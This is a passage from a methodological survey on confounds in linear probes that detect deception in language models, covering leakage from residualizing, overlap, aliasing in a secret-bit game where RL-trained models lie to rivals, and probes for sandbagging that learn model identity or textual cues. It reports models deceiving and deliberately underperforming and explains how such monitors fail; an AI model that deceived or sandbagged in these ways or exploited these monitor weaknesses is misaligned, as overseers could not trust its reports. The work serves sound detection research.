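The same calculation works for a frozen probe. In the running example, the adjusted effect of deception on the score was 0.84. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.5 per coordinate, t is about 16 and the robustness value is 39%. An unmeasured property such as a hostile tone would have to explain 39% of the remaining variance in both the label and the score to account for the whole effect.

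That is less reassuring than it sounds, because role-play already explains 64% of the label's variance, leaving only 36%. If hostility is unrelated to role-play and explains 16% of the label's variance, a quarter as much as role-play does, it explains 16/36 = 44% of what remains. It would then need to explain only 32% of the remaining variance in the score. *Long Story Short* notes that, in general, controls that predict the treatment well increase the potential bias from anything still omitted. For the same reason, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr* against simply assuming that an unmeasured variable explains the same shares of variance as a measured one, which can seriously understate the bias.

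*Long Story Short* extends the analysis to double machine learning. The bias becomes the product of the two strengths, a scale factor that can be estimated from the data, and the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two nuisance models. If the correlation is unknown, setting it to 1 gives an upper bound on the bias.

The paper applies this to 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. Eligible workers had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others, but only about $9,000 more after a flexible adjustment for income, age and other characteristics. Employers who offer the plans may also differ in other ways, such as how much they contribute. The paper assumes that these differences explain about 4% of the remaining variance in assets and 3% of the remaining variance in eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, but the lower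 confidence limit for the effect would still be $2,497.

Sensitivity analysis also covers mistakes in the shape of a nuisance model, since Cinelli and Hazlett treat a missing nonlinear term as another omitted variable. In the length example, z² explains half the label's variance and all of the remaining variance in the score, and their formula gives the correct bias of 0.5. The method can't establish whether a confounder of a given strength exists.

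### Residuals that still reveal the nuisance variable

Some researchers residualize the activations and then train an ordinary probe on the residuals. This can make the probe look better than it is, especially if they residualize before splitting the data into training and test sets.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 personas, each with one deceptive and one honest answer, and the activations are pure noise. The researcher subtracts each persona's average activation, which makes the two residuals in each pair exact opposites. One answer from each pair then goes into the training set and the other into the test set. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit the 1,000 training labels perfectly. Each test example has the opposite residual and the opposite label from its partner in the training set, so the probe also classifies the test set perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, although the activations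 contain no information about deception. Keeping both answers from a persona in the same set prevents this.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, avoided that mistake by fitting the regression on training data only, but still found a problem. They studied a standard procedure in biomedical machine learning, which regresses each feature on the confounds and trains a classifier on the residuals. As an extreme test, they used the target itself as the confound, so removing it should have made prediction harder. Instead, on data about which bank customers would open a term deposit, removing it raised a small decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98.

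Removing a confound can legitimately improve prediction by uncovering a signal that the confound had masked. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature across examples, which destroyed any relationship with the target. The tree's AUROC was 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after they regressed the target out of those features, so the regression itself must have added the information about the target.

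They repeated the extreme test on ten benchmark datasets. Removal improved decision trees on eight of them, random forests and small neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with curved boundaries on five. Logistic regression got worse, as it should. They found no leakage with linear models, though they don't rule it out.

One cause of leakage is that removing a yes-or-no confound subtracts a different average from each group. A feature that was always 0 or 1 then takes four values, and a decision tree can identify an example's group from the value. With two such features from heart patients, the tree had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74 before removal, and 5 nodes and an AUROC of 0.99 after. Skewed continuous features can leak for a similar reason.

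Leakage also occurs with realistic confounds. Hamdan and colleagues trained random forests to recognize attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in a sample of 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91, and with that adjustment even shuffled features reached 0.84. The resulting classifier could diagnose people with ADHD because they are depressed, which the adjustment was meant to prevent.

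*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports a milder case, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions from speech. The paper attributes this to leakage, but a small improvement could also come from uncovering a signal that these variables had masked.

Raw activations are continuous, but many interpretability researchers work with sparse features, which are zero on most examples. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in role-play and 0.1 elsewhere. Subtracting each group's mean turns its zeros into −0.3 in role-play and −0.1 elsewhere, so a decision tree can identify role-play examples from these values.

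A quick test for leakage is to shuffle the features before residualizing and then train a probe on the result. If the probe beats chance, the procedure leaks. Passing the test is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Hamdan and colleagues constructed a case of leakage that this test missed. They detected it only by shuffling the features within each value of the confound, which preserved the relationship between the confound and the feature.

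EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* reports that partialling z out of activations can backfire, as it did with the chest tubes in the X-ray study. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the residuals often extracted z better than networks trained on the original data. The residuals depend on each example's true value of z, so they can contain new information about it even after all linear information is removed. Ordinary LEACE avoids this because it doesn't use z when it edits an activation.

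LEACE can still leave nonlinear information behind, because it only equalizes averages. Suppose a coordinate is always 3 or −3 in role-play and 1 or −1 otherwise, with both signs equally common. The averages match, but the square is 9 in role-play and 1 otherwise, which identifies role-play perfectly. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to remove this remaining information step by step. The strongest version of their method applies LEACE, removes the largest differences in how the two groups vary, and then trains a neural network to find what is left. The method edits the activations to weaken the network's predictions while keeping them close to the pattern of natural activations. Every eight rounds it trains a new network, because removing the easiest signal can expose another.

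Erasing more information doesn't always make a variable harder to learn. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives a method that removes everything a quadratic function could use to predict the variable. On image classification, LEACE consistently slowed learning, but quadratic erasure slowed it on some datasets and sped it up on others. A nuisance variable that one probe can't find may therefore still be available to another, so testing the residuals with a linear probe isn't enough if the final detector is nonlinear.

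### When little of the label is left

The denominator of the bias formula is the variance of the residual label. If the nuisance variables predict the label well, little variance remains, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator. Saco (2025), in *Finite-Sample Failures and Condition-Number Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, measures this with a condition number,

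κ = 1 / (average of ỹ²).

A large κ means that the estimate depends on small differences in the label and may be unstable.

Saco tested this in simulations with a true effect of 1 and ten control variables, which explained 75%, 90% or 97% of the variance in the treatment. Each setting had 500 simulated datasets. With 2,000 examples per dataset, two of the methods for fitting the nuisance models gave these results:

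| Treatment variance explained by controls | Nuisance models | Median κ | Average bias | Average width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Linear regression | 0.73 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 94.6% |
| 75% | Random forest | 0.59 | −0.025 | 0.084 | 82.4% |
| 90% | Linear regression | 2.20 | 0.000 | 0.168 | 95.4% |
| 90% | Random forest | 1.23 | −0.061 | 0.135 | 59.8% |
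| 97% | Linear regression | 7.89 | 0.004 | 0.317 | 95.0% |
| 97% | Random forest | 2.01 | −0.104 | 0.191 | 39.8% |

With linear regression, the intervals were wider when the labels varied too little, but they still contained the true effect as often as they should. Lasso, a penalized linear regression, performed similarly. The random forests gave narrower intervals that often missed the true effect, and they missed it more often with more data. In the 97% setting, 96.4% of the forests' intervals contained the true effect with 500 examples, but only 39.8% did with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed by half and the bias didn't shrink.

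The forests failed even though their κ was lower. The bias formula suggests that κ was lower because the forests residualized the treatment worse, whereas Saco attributes it to better residualization. The treatment in these simulations is a linear function of the controls plus noise, so the linear model's residual variance of 1/7.89 = 0.13 is close to the true one. The forests left a residual variance of 1/2.01 = 0.50, about three quarters of which could have been predicted from the controls. A low κ can therefore mean either that plenty of independent variation remains or that the nuisance model is poor.

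The condition number κ also depends on the label's units. Saco classifies values of 2 or more as severely ill-conditioned. But a yes-or-no label has a variance of at most 0.25, so its κ is at least 4 unless the nuisance model does worse than a constant guess. In the running example κ is 11, although the adjustment works well with enough data. The share of the label's variance that remains after adjustment, 36% in that example, is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on units.

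Researchers comparing label models on held-out examples should prefer the one with the least residual variance, and so the highest κ. The true residual v is the same for every model, so any additional variance comes from that model's errors. The smaller residual may give a wider confidence interval, but a worse model's extra precision comes from nuisance signal it failed to remove.

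## When can a confound not be separated from the concept?

The better the nuisance variables predict the label, the fewer examples are left to distinguish deception from role-play. If all the deceptive examples are role-play and none of the honest ones are, no such examples remain, and neither more data of the same kind nor a better nuisance model will help. Adjustment can also remove too much, by holding fixed something that is part of the concept or a result of it.

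### Overlap

Adjustment needs overlap, which means that deceptive and honest examples both occur at every value of the nuisance variables. If e(z) is the share of deceptive examples among those with nuisance values z, then e(z) must be above 0 and below 1 everywhere. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, examine strict overlap, which keeps e(z) between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Flexible methods such as double machine learning need this stronger condition to estimate an average effect reliably. The lowest variance they can achieve includes the term

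average of [σ²/e(z) + σ²/(1 − e(z))],

where σ² is the noise variance. The term grows without limit as e(z) approaches 0 or 1.

In the running example, e(z) is 0.9 with role-play and 0.1 without. The table shows what happens as role-play follows the label more closely.

| Share of examples where role-play matches the label | Correlation | Exceptions per 1,000 examples | Data needed, relative to no correlation |
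|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 100 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.98 | 10 | 25 times |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 1 | 250 times |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

When the correlation is 1, y and z are the same column of numbers, and the regression can estimate only the sum a + b, here (2.2, 1.6). An effect of (1, 0) for deception and (1.2, 1.6) for role-play fits the data exactly as well as no effect for deception and (2.2, 1.6) for role-play. Software may still return a direction, but how it splits the sum depends on the method rather than the data. A program that drops z as a duplicate returns (2.2, 1.6) for deception, while ridge regression with a tiny penalty returns (1.1, 0.8) for each variable.

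A lack of overlap is easier to miss with a continuous variable such as length, because the regression can extrapolate. Suppose honest answers have 0 to 200 tokens and deceptive ones 300 to 500, with equal numbers of each, spread evenly over those ranges. One coordinate of the activation rises by 1 per 100 tokens up to 200 tokens and then stays level, and deception has no effect on it. A linear regression of this coordinate on the label and length estimates a deception effect of −0.5. A curve would fit better, but with no honest answers above 200 tokens, the data don't determine how the honest curve continues.

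Stronger assumptions can make up for weaker overlap, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. The partially linear model, for example, assumes that deception moves the activations in the same way everywhere, which lets it estimate a from the prompts where both labels occur and apply it to the rest. But if a persona always lies, the data cannot confirm that the estimate holds for that persona. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that in such cases it is hard even to say what the missing counterpart would be. For example, an honest answer from a character defined as a liar may not be meaningful.

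Adding nuisance variables makes a missing confound less likely but makes overlap harder to satisfy. Suppose each of many independent properties occurs in 60% of deceptive examples and 40% of honest ones. One property predicts the label with 60% accuracy, ten together with 73%, and a hundred with about 98%. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier can predict the label from the nuisance variables with accuracy above 1 − η. Training such a classifier is therefore a useful check before adjusting. If it reaches 99% accuracy on new examples, η can be at most 0.01.

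They also prove that, as the number of variables grows, strict overlap forces the difference between the two groups' means, averaged across variables, toward zero unless the variables are strongly correlated with one another. Strict overlap can fail even with a single variable. If answer length were normally distributed in both groups but with different means, almost all extremely long answers would belong to one group. Researchers often discard examples where e(z) is close to 0 or 1, but the resulting direction then describes only the examples they kept.

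### One dataset for each kind of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) test whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalizes from observations, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They use 250 tasks of each kind, but draw each kind from a different dataset: logic questions from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction, and a choice between two explanations from αNLI for abduction.

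Sahoo and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 32 of 40 that identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used ridge regression to predict the activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and trained a new probe on the residuals. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

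The fall to chance follows from the design, however. Each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, so regressing on the dataset amounts to regressing on the kind of reasoning. Subtracting the prediction gives all three kinds nearly the same average activation, which, by LEACE's theorem on equal averages, leaves linear probes almost nothing to use. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen had a perfectly clear representation of deduction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that format accounts for everything, because these data can't separate reasoning from format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the dataset in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that adjusts only for option count and length to future work.

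Their reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier given only the number of options also appears to be wrong. Only the abductive tasks have two options, so a classifier can get all 250 of those right. Guessing "deductive" for the other 500 gets another 250 right, for a total of 66.7%. A classifier would get 33.3% if it received the same number for every task.

When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two datasets with four options, a probe still separated them almost perfectly, so option count isn't the whole explanation. The probe could have used vocabulary, subject matter or the kind of reasoning.

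Two other experiments provide evidence that doesn't follow from the design. One compared each solution the model wrote with descriptions of the three reasoning styles, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. If this figure covers all 750 solutions, it is too far above the chance rate of 33.3% to be luck, so the solutions do differ somewhat. But the match is weak for a model that answered 86% of the tasks correctly, which suggests that it reasons in much the same way on all three. The hand-written descriptions may have missed subtler differences.

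The other experiment added the difference between two kinds' average activations to the model's activations on at most 15 tasks it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% with 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions apparently did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 0.286. The gap in solve rates is only about one task, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Unlike the residual probe, these experiments give some reason to doubt that Qwen has distinct modes of reasoning.

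### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu uses "perfect aliasing" to mean that two candidate labels agree on every training example. In the ally rounds of the secret-bit game described earlier, for example, the true bit always matches the required answer, whereas the two are opposites in rounds with a rival.

A probe that tracks the required answer ranks rival rounds backwards when judged as a truth detector. The labels for the truth and the required answer are reversed on these rounds, so the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer. This could explain why other researchers found truth probes with AUROCs of about 0.37 on models that deceive, though those results could also mean that the models had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

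Jayabahu trained models by reinforcement learning to play the game. The models answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed at random from round to round, so a probe couldn't identify the bit from the letter. The table gives the final-layer AUROC for the true bit in new rounds with a rival.

| Model | Answers to the rival | Probe trained on ally rounds | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
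| Gemma-2-9B, three training runs | Always false | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always false | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different training settings | The same value every time | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | The same value every time | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the first two rows therefore don't show that the truth had disappeared from the activations. The other two rows show that perfect aliasing doesn't always produce an inverted probe. Perfect aliasing doesn't determine what a probe learns, which can differ between models. The correlation between the true bit and the required answer is 1 among ally rounds. It falls to 0 when there are equal numbers of ally and rival rounds, so there is full overlap.

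The comparison is limited because the probes trained on both kinds of round had about 700 examples, against about 350 for the others, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Training on both kinds of round also required labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Because the prompt stated the secret bit, the probe may have read a copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived reliably in that version.

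A perfect probe score does not show that the model uses the direction. Adding the successful probe's direction to Gemma's activations, at strengths up to 1.35 times their typical size, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also make it transfer less reliably. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes retrained on the ally rounds of each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in rival rounds, while one probe with fixed weights stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, both probes classified new ally rounds perfectly, but on the same rival rounds the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Fixed weights don't always transfer well either, since directions learned when the prompt stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work it out.

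Jayabahu recommends training truth probes on both compliant and deceptive examples where labels exist, and reporting results from a fixed probe alongside those from retrained ones. Jayabahu also recommends varying which symbol stands for which answer, and reporting deception rates separately for each true value. Without separate rates, the models that always gave the rival the same value look like partial deceivers, because their answer is false about half the time. The other recommendations are to account for each model's chat format when choosing token positions, and to report uncertainty.

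Aliasing can also be partial. In datasets that pair an honest instruction with a deceptive one, the label often records the instruction, although the researcher wants to detect lying. Among cases where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie, the two labels agree at the rate

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction].

With one pair of instructions, Gemma-2-9B never lied when told to be honest and always lied when told to deceive, so the label for the instruction and the label for lying agreed on every example. Across five wordings, it lied 12% of the time under honest instructions and 85% of the time under deceptive ones, and the labels agreed on 86% of examples. Only examples where the labels disagree can show which one a probe follows. Getting 25 such examples on average takes 500 examples in total if the labels agree 95% of the time,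 and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

### Controls that contain the label

Adjusting for an embedding of the whole text to cover confounds that nobody measured is risky, because a good embedding also contains the concept. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply. The text determines whether an email is polite, so politeness no longer varies once a researcher adjusts for all of the text.

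Their solution is to keep only the information in the text that helps predict the outcome. A language model predicts the outcome for each text twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude. These two predictions serve as the controls in double machine learning. They leave out words that reveal politeness but don't otherwise help predict the outcome, so polite and rude texts can have the same control values.

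In simulations based on Amazon reviews, where the true effect was 0 or 1, this method's average error was between 0.002 and 0.114. Using the predictions directly, without double machine learning, gave errors from 0.076 to 0.563. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57 to 87% of the time, compared with 0 to 2% for the direct method. Among real complaints to a consumer finance agency, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance by 20 points.

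A researcher could test an existing probe this way by using its score as the outcome. Estimating a whole concept direction would be harder because each of its thousands of coordinates is a separate outcome that would need its own pair of predictions.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, where they steer a language model to write responses with more or less of a feature, such as insults, to measure how the feature affects readers. Because steering changes other things too, they adjust for an embedding of each response. A rich embedding predicts the feature almost perfectly, which leaves no overlap between responses with more of the feature and those with less, while a crude embedding misses some of the other changes.

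One proposal is to remove the feature from the embedding first, using either of two methods. The first predicts each coordinate of the embedding from the feature's label and keeps the residual. The second drops the embeddings' first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, because it contained much of the information about the feature.

Partialling out removes from the label what the controls predict. In the coordinate-by-coordinate method, Feldman and colleagues instead remove from the controls what the label predicts, which can also remove the confounding information. In a linear regression, controls that are uncorrelated with the label don't change the label's coefficient, so the estimate in the running example would still be the unadjusted difference in means, a + 0.8b.

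A flexible model would have a different problem because it could infer the label from the residual of role-play, which is 0.1 or −0.9 for deceptive examples and 0.9 or −0.1 for honest ones. The two classes share no residual values, so overlap fails again. Embeddings have continuous coordinates, so the label is harder to recover from their residuals.

Feldman and colleagues prove a bound on the bias that remains after imperfect adjustment:

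|bias| ≤ 2Lδ.

Here δ is the largest difference that remains, among texts with the same control values, between those with and without the feature in everything else that matters to readers. This difference is the average distance one group's properties would have to move to match the other's. L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of this difference. The bound also requires some overlap between the two groups given the controls.

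Their proof establishes a bound half as large, Lδ. At given control values, the error in the average outcome with the feature is at most Lδ times the share of texts without it, and the error in the average outcome without the feature is at most Lδ times the share of texts with it. The shares add up to 1, so the two errors add up to at most Lδ. For example, if the groups still differ by 40 tokens in length and the outcome changes by at most 0.5 per 100 tokens, the bias is at most 0.2. The researcher can't calculate δ if some of the other properties are unmeasured.

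To test the methods, Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts with three language models and simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. For features that responded well to steering, the average size of the bias, by language model, was:

| Controls | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 3.9 to 4.3 |
| Each coordinate residualized | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| First principal component dropped | 1.0 to 1.2 |

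Adjusting for the full embedding produced errors almost as large as the effect. For features that responded weakly, the coordinate-by-coordinate method sometimes failed completely. Its average bias on texts from Qwen was 379, compared with 0.8 for dropping the first component.

These simulations test overlap better than they test confounding. Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings, so the method controlled for exactly the variables that mattered. Residualizing each coordinate also gives the two groups nearly equal averages, which leaves little confounding to remove. With real readers, the information removed from the embedding could also affect the outcome.

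### Common causes, mediators and colliders

Even with good overlap, adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains which variables to adjust for, using diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. In the examples below, deception is something the model does that leaves traces in its activations.

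| Variable to adjust for | Its role | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | Common cause | deception ← role-play prompt → activations |
| Evasive wording | Mediator | deception → evasive wording → activations |
| Reviewer's flag | Collider | deception → reviewer's flag ← hostile tone → activations |

A common cause is the ordinary confound, so adjusting for it removes a misleading association.

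A mediator carries part of the concept's effect. Suppose deception moves the activations by (1, 0) directly. It also raises the share of answers with evasive wording from 20% to 80%, and evasive wording moves the activations by (0, 2). The total effect of deception is then (1, 1.2), while the effect with wording held fixed is (1, 0). Both are legitimate targets, and a researcher who wants to detect lies told in plain language might prefer (1, 0). If deception affected the activations only through evasive wording, the effect with wording held fixed would be zero.

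A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it creates an association between them. Suppose half the transcripts are deceptive and, independently, half are hostile. A reviewer flags every transcript that is deceptive, hostile or both. All the flagged honest transcripts are hostile, but only half of the flagged deceptive ones are. If hostility moves the activations by u, adjusting for the flag changes the estimated deception direction from a to a − 0.5u. Keeping only flagged transcripts has the same effect, so how researchers select transcripts can introduce this bias before they run any regression.

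A variable can be both a mediator and a collider. Cinelli and colleagues discuss an example in which babies of smokers had a higher risk of death than other babies, but a lower risk among babies with low birth weight. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and malnutrition, which may be more dangerous. A small baby is more likely to have one of those problems if its mother doesn't smoke. Comparing honest and dishonest answers that are equally evasive carries a similar risk. An honest answer may be evasive for another reason, such as a sensitive topic, and that reason may also show in the activations.

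Other properties are part of the concept's definition. Suppose a researcher defines deception as a false statement made with intent to mislead, and adjusts for both falsehood and intent. Together they determine the label, so a flexible nuisance model leaves nothing to estimate. A linear regression still returns a direction:

h(false, intended) − h(false, unintended) − h(true, intended) + h(true, unintended),

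where each h is an average activation. This is zero if falsehood and intent each shift the activations by a fixed amount. The researcher might then conclude that the model doesn't represent deception, when it represents both of its parts. Adjusting for falsehood alone is more useful, because it compares lies with honest mistakes and so isolates intent.

Double machine learning can't choose the right controls by itself. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, simulated datasets with 1,000 observations, 100 candidate controls and a true effect of 1. They used lasso to select the variables that predict the treatment or the outcome, then adjusted for all of them. The table shows the bias when one or ten of the candidates were relevant.

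| Role of the relevant candidates | Bias with one | Bias with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Collider unaffected by the treatment | −0.054 | −0.120 |
| Mediator that shares an unmeasured cause with the outcome | −0.134 | −0.534 |

For the mediators, bias is measured relative to the direct effect. The method selects bad controls because they often predict the treatment well. The second row shows that a control can be bad even if the treatment does not affect it. In that case, one unmeasured factor influences the control and the treatment, and another influences the control and the outcome. For example, a study of whether civic engagement spreads between friends can find a false effect, because personality influences both whom people befriend and how engaged they are.

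Hünermund and colleagues found that, in real data on American wages, adding marital status to the candidate controls made the estimated wage gap between men and women 10.6% larger on average than in the benchmark regression. They argue that marital status is probably a mediator that shares unmeasured causes with wages. They recommend using a small set of controls and justifying each one.

*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) explains that researchers can't test directly whether a control is bad or whether an important confounder is missing, so they must justify their choice of controls from what they know about the subject. If the collider in the second row also affected the outcome directly, leaving it out would cause one bias and including it would cause another. Cinelli and colleagues show that which bias is larger depends on further assumptions, and they suggest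 a sensitivity analysis with plausible limits on the unmeasured factors.

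## How much nuisance signal do probes carry?

Researchers have tested probes for nuisance signal by regressing the nuisance variable out, by holding it fixed, and by building data in which its relationship to the label is reversed. These tests give numbers with different meanings. In the running example, deception raises the score of the difference-in-means probe by 0.84 and role-play raises it by 1.88. With noise of 0.5 per coordinate, this one probe gets the following AUROCs:

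| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 90% of deceptive and 10% of honest examples are role-play | 0.97 |
| All examples are role-play | 0.88 |
| 10% of deceptive and 90% of honest examples are role-play | 0.23 |
| Only the honest examples are role-play | 0.07 |

When all examples are role-play, the AUROC depends on deception alone. When only the honest examples are role-play, an AUROC below 0.5 means that role-play raises the score more than deception does. A probe with an AUROC above 0.5 may still respond to role-play. If role-play raised the score by 0.6 instead of 1.88, the AUROC on this reversed test would be 0.63.

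### Length, wording and numbers

Di Cicco (2026) regresses out a confound in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which tests whether a model's activations before it writes any code predict whether the code will work. Qwen3-4B solved 178 of 444 programming tasks at the first attempt. A probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881.

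Prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore regressed each of the activation's 2,560 coordinates on the number of prompt tokens, using only the training tasks. Di Cicco then subtracted the predictions from the training and test activations and trained a new probe on the residuals. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.842, so length can't account for most of the original probe's performance.

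The fall of 0.039 isn't an exact measure of the contamination, however, because Di Cicco residualized the activations but not the label. The subtraction therefore also removed any correctness signal that varies with length. Erasing chest tubes from X-ray embeddings weakened the signal for collapsed lungs in the same way. One could get a cleaner estimate from the data by regressing the probe's score on success and length together.

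The adjustment was also linear. Three more flexible models, including a random forest and a small neural network, predicted success from length no better than logistic regression. This is somewhat reassuring, because a curved relationship between length and activations does little harm if the relationship between length and success is straight. But the comparison used AUROC, which measures only ranking, so the result would be the same for a straight line and for any curve that only rises or only falls.

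The reported margin of ±0.008 around 0.881 reflects 50 random divisions of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula gives about ±0.035 for a new sample of tasks. Di Cicco also adjusted only for length, although the tasks vary in difficulty. A probe that recognizes hard problems would predict failure without representing anything about the code the model is about to write. That is acceptable if the goal is only to predict failures, but a test of whether the model anticipates its own mistakes should also include difficulty in the regression.

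*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) holds the wording fixed for one probe but not for another. In its experiments, a model reads a workplace chat in which four sources give conflicting estimates, and one source supports its estimate with a method and some statistics. One probe distinguishes possible from impossible statistics. The two versions of the chat used for this probe describe the method in identical words, and in the public-health scenario they differ by only two characters. The other probe distinguishes suitable from unsuitable methods, and the whole description of the method changes between versions.

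Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on others. The method probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen 32B and 0.92 on OLMo 3.1, while the statistics probe had 0.52 and 0.56. They conclude that the models represent whether a text sounds methodologically sound, but not whether its numbers are valid. Testing on a new scenario rules out words specific to one subject as the explanation, but the method probe could still rely on general vocabulary or length. Partialling out length would be difficult because the descriptions come from a small set of templates, so within a scenario a description's length nearly determines its type.

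When the model read the claim on its own, the statistics probe averaged 0.40 and 0.46. Counting a perfectly backwards ranking as a perfect one raises these averages to 0.87 and 0.88, which makes the probe seem to do much better. Probes trained on the public-health scenario ranked the other two scenarios exactly backwards. Pradhan and Goley explain that the impossible statistics are too precise in those two scenarios, while in public health a correlation is too high. The probe may also have learned some surface feature of the numerals that accompanies impossible values in two scenarios and possible values in the third. Holding the wording fixed doesn't prevent this, because the numerals have to differ.

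### Detectors that learned the source or the text

The deception result to test comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They trained one probe on honest and dishonest instructions and another on short role-play scenarios. They called white-box probes promising but judged current performance insufficient for a robust defence.

One confound is which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied probes that detect sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) from embeddings of the text instead of from activations. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

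The 2% alone doesn't show that the detectors had no information about deception, because the proportion caught depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. In a more informative test, the detectors were also highly accurate at separating one model's honest texts from another's, a task that involves no deception. Another method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of the sandbagging with 5% false alarms.

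A regression on the mixed data could include the source model as a nuisance variable if at least one model contributed both honest and deceptive texts. If each model contributed only one kind, the source would fully determine the label and the regression could not separate their effects, as in the reasoning-mode study. Lin and colleagues found a related confound when a trusted language model served as the monitor. Its suspicion ratings largely tracked whether the answers were wrong.

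A transcript can also state the behaviour openly, for example in a system prompt that orders the model to underperform or in reasoning where the model plans to. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing such evidence lowered probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points in tests of sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the same study, on models trained to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on unfiltered transcripts.

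This test controls for textual evidence by removing all of it. The comparison with specially trained models changes the model as well as the text, so part of the drop could come from how those models represent the behaviour. The two kinds of evidence also play different causal roles. An order to underperform is a common cause of the behaviour and the activations, so it belongs in the regression. Reasoning in which the model plans to underperform is closer to a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of what a monitor could legitimately use. Scoring each transcript with and without each kind of evidence would show how much each contributes. Partialling the evidence out would require some sandbagging transcripts without it and some honest ones with it.

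### Truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on lies told in character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. They collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which the persona's beliefs contradict the facts. Three models answered each question twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant, giving 8,916 responses. The first author checked the retained answers by hand.

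In these data, the system prompt reveals the label. Likelihood also follows truth, since the honest answer was more probable than the lie in 83% of pairs on average. To hold the prompt fixed, they placed both answers under the persona prompt. They also built three smaller datasets, each of which reverses one confound on every example:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that rewards wrong answers. After a run of them, another wrong answer is almost certain.
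- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and states that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The true answer contradicts her belief.
- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is given as (13) and a false one as [11]. Other examples demand round brackets.

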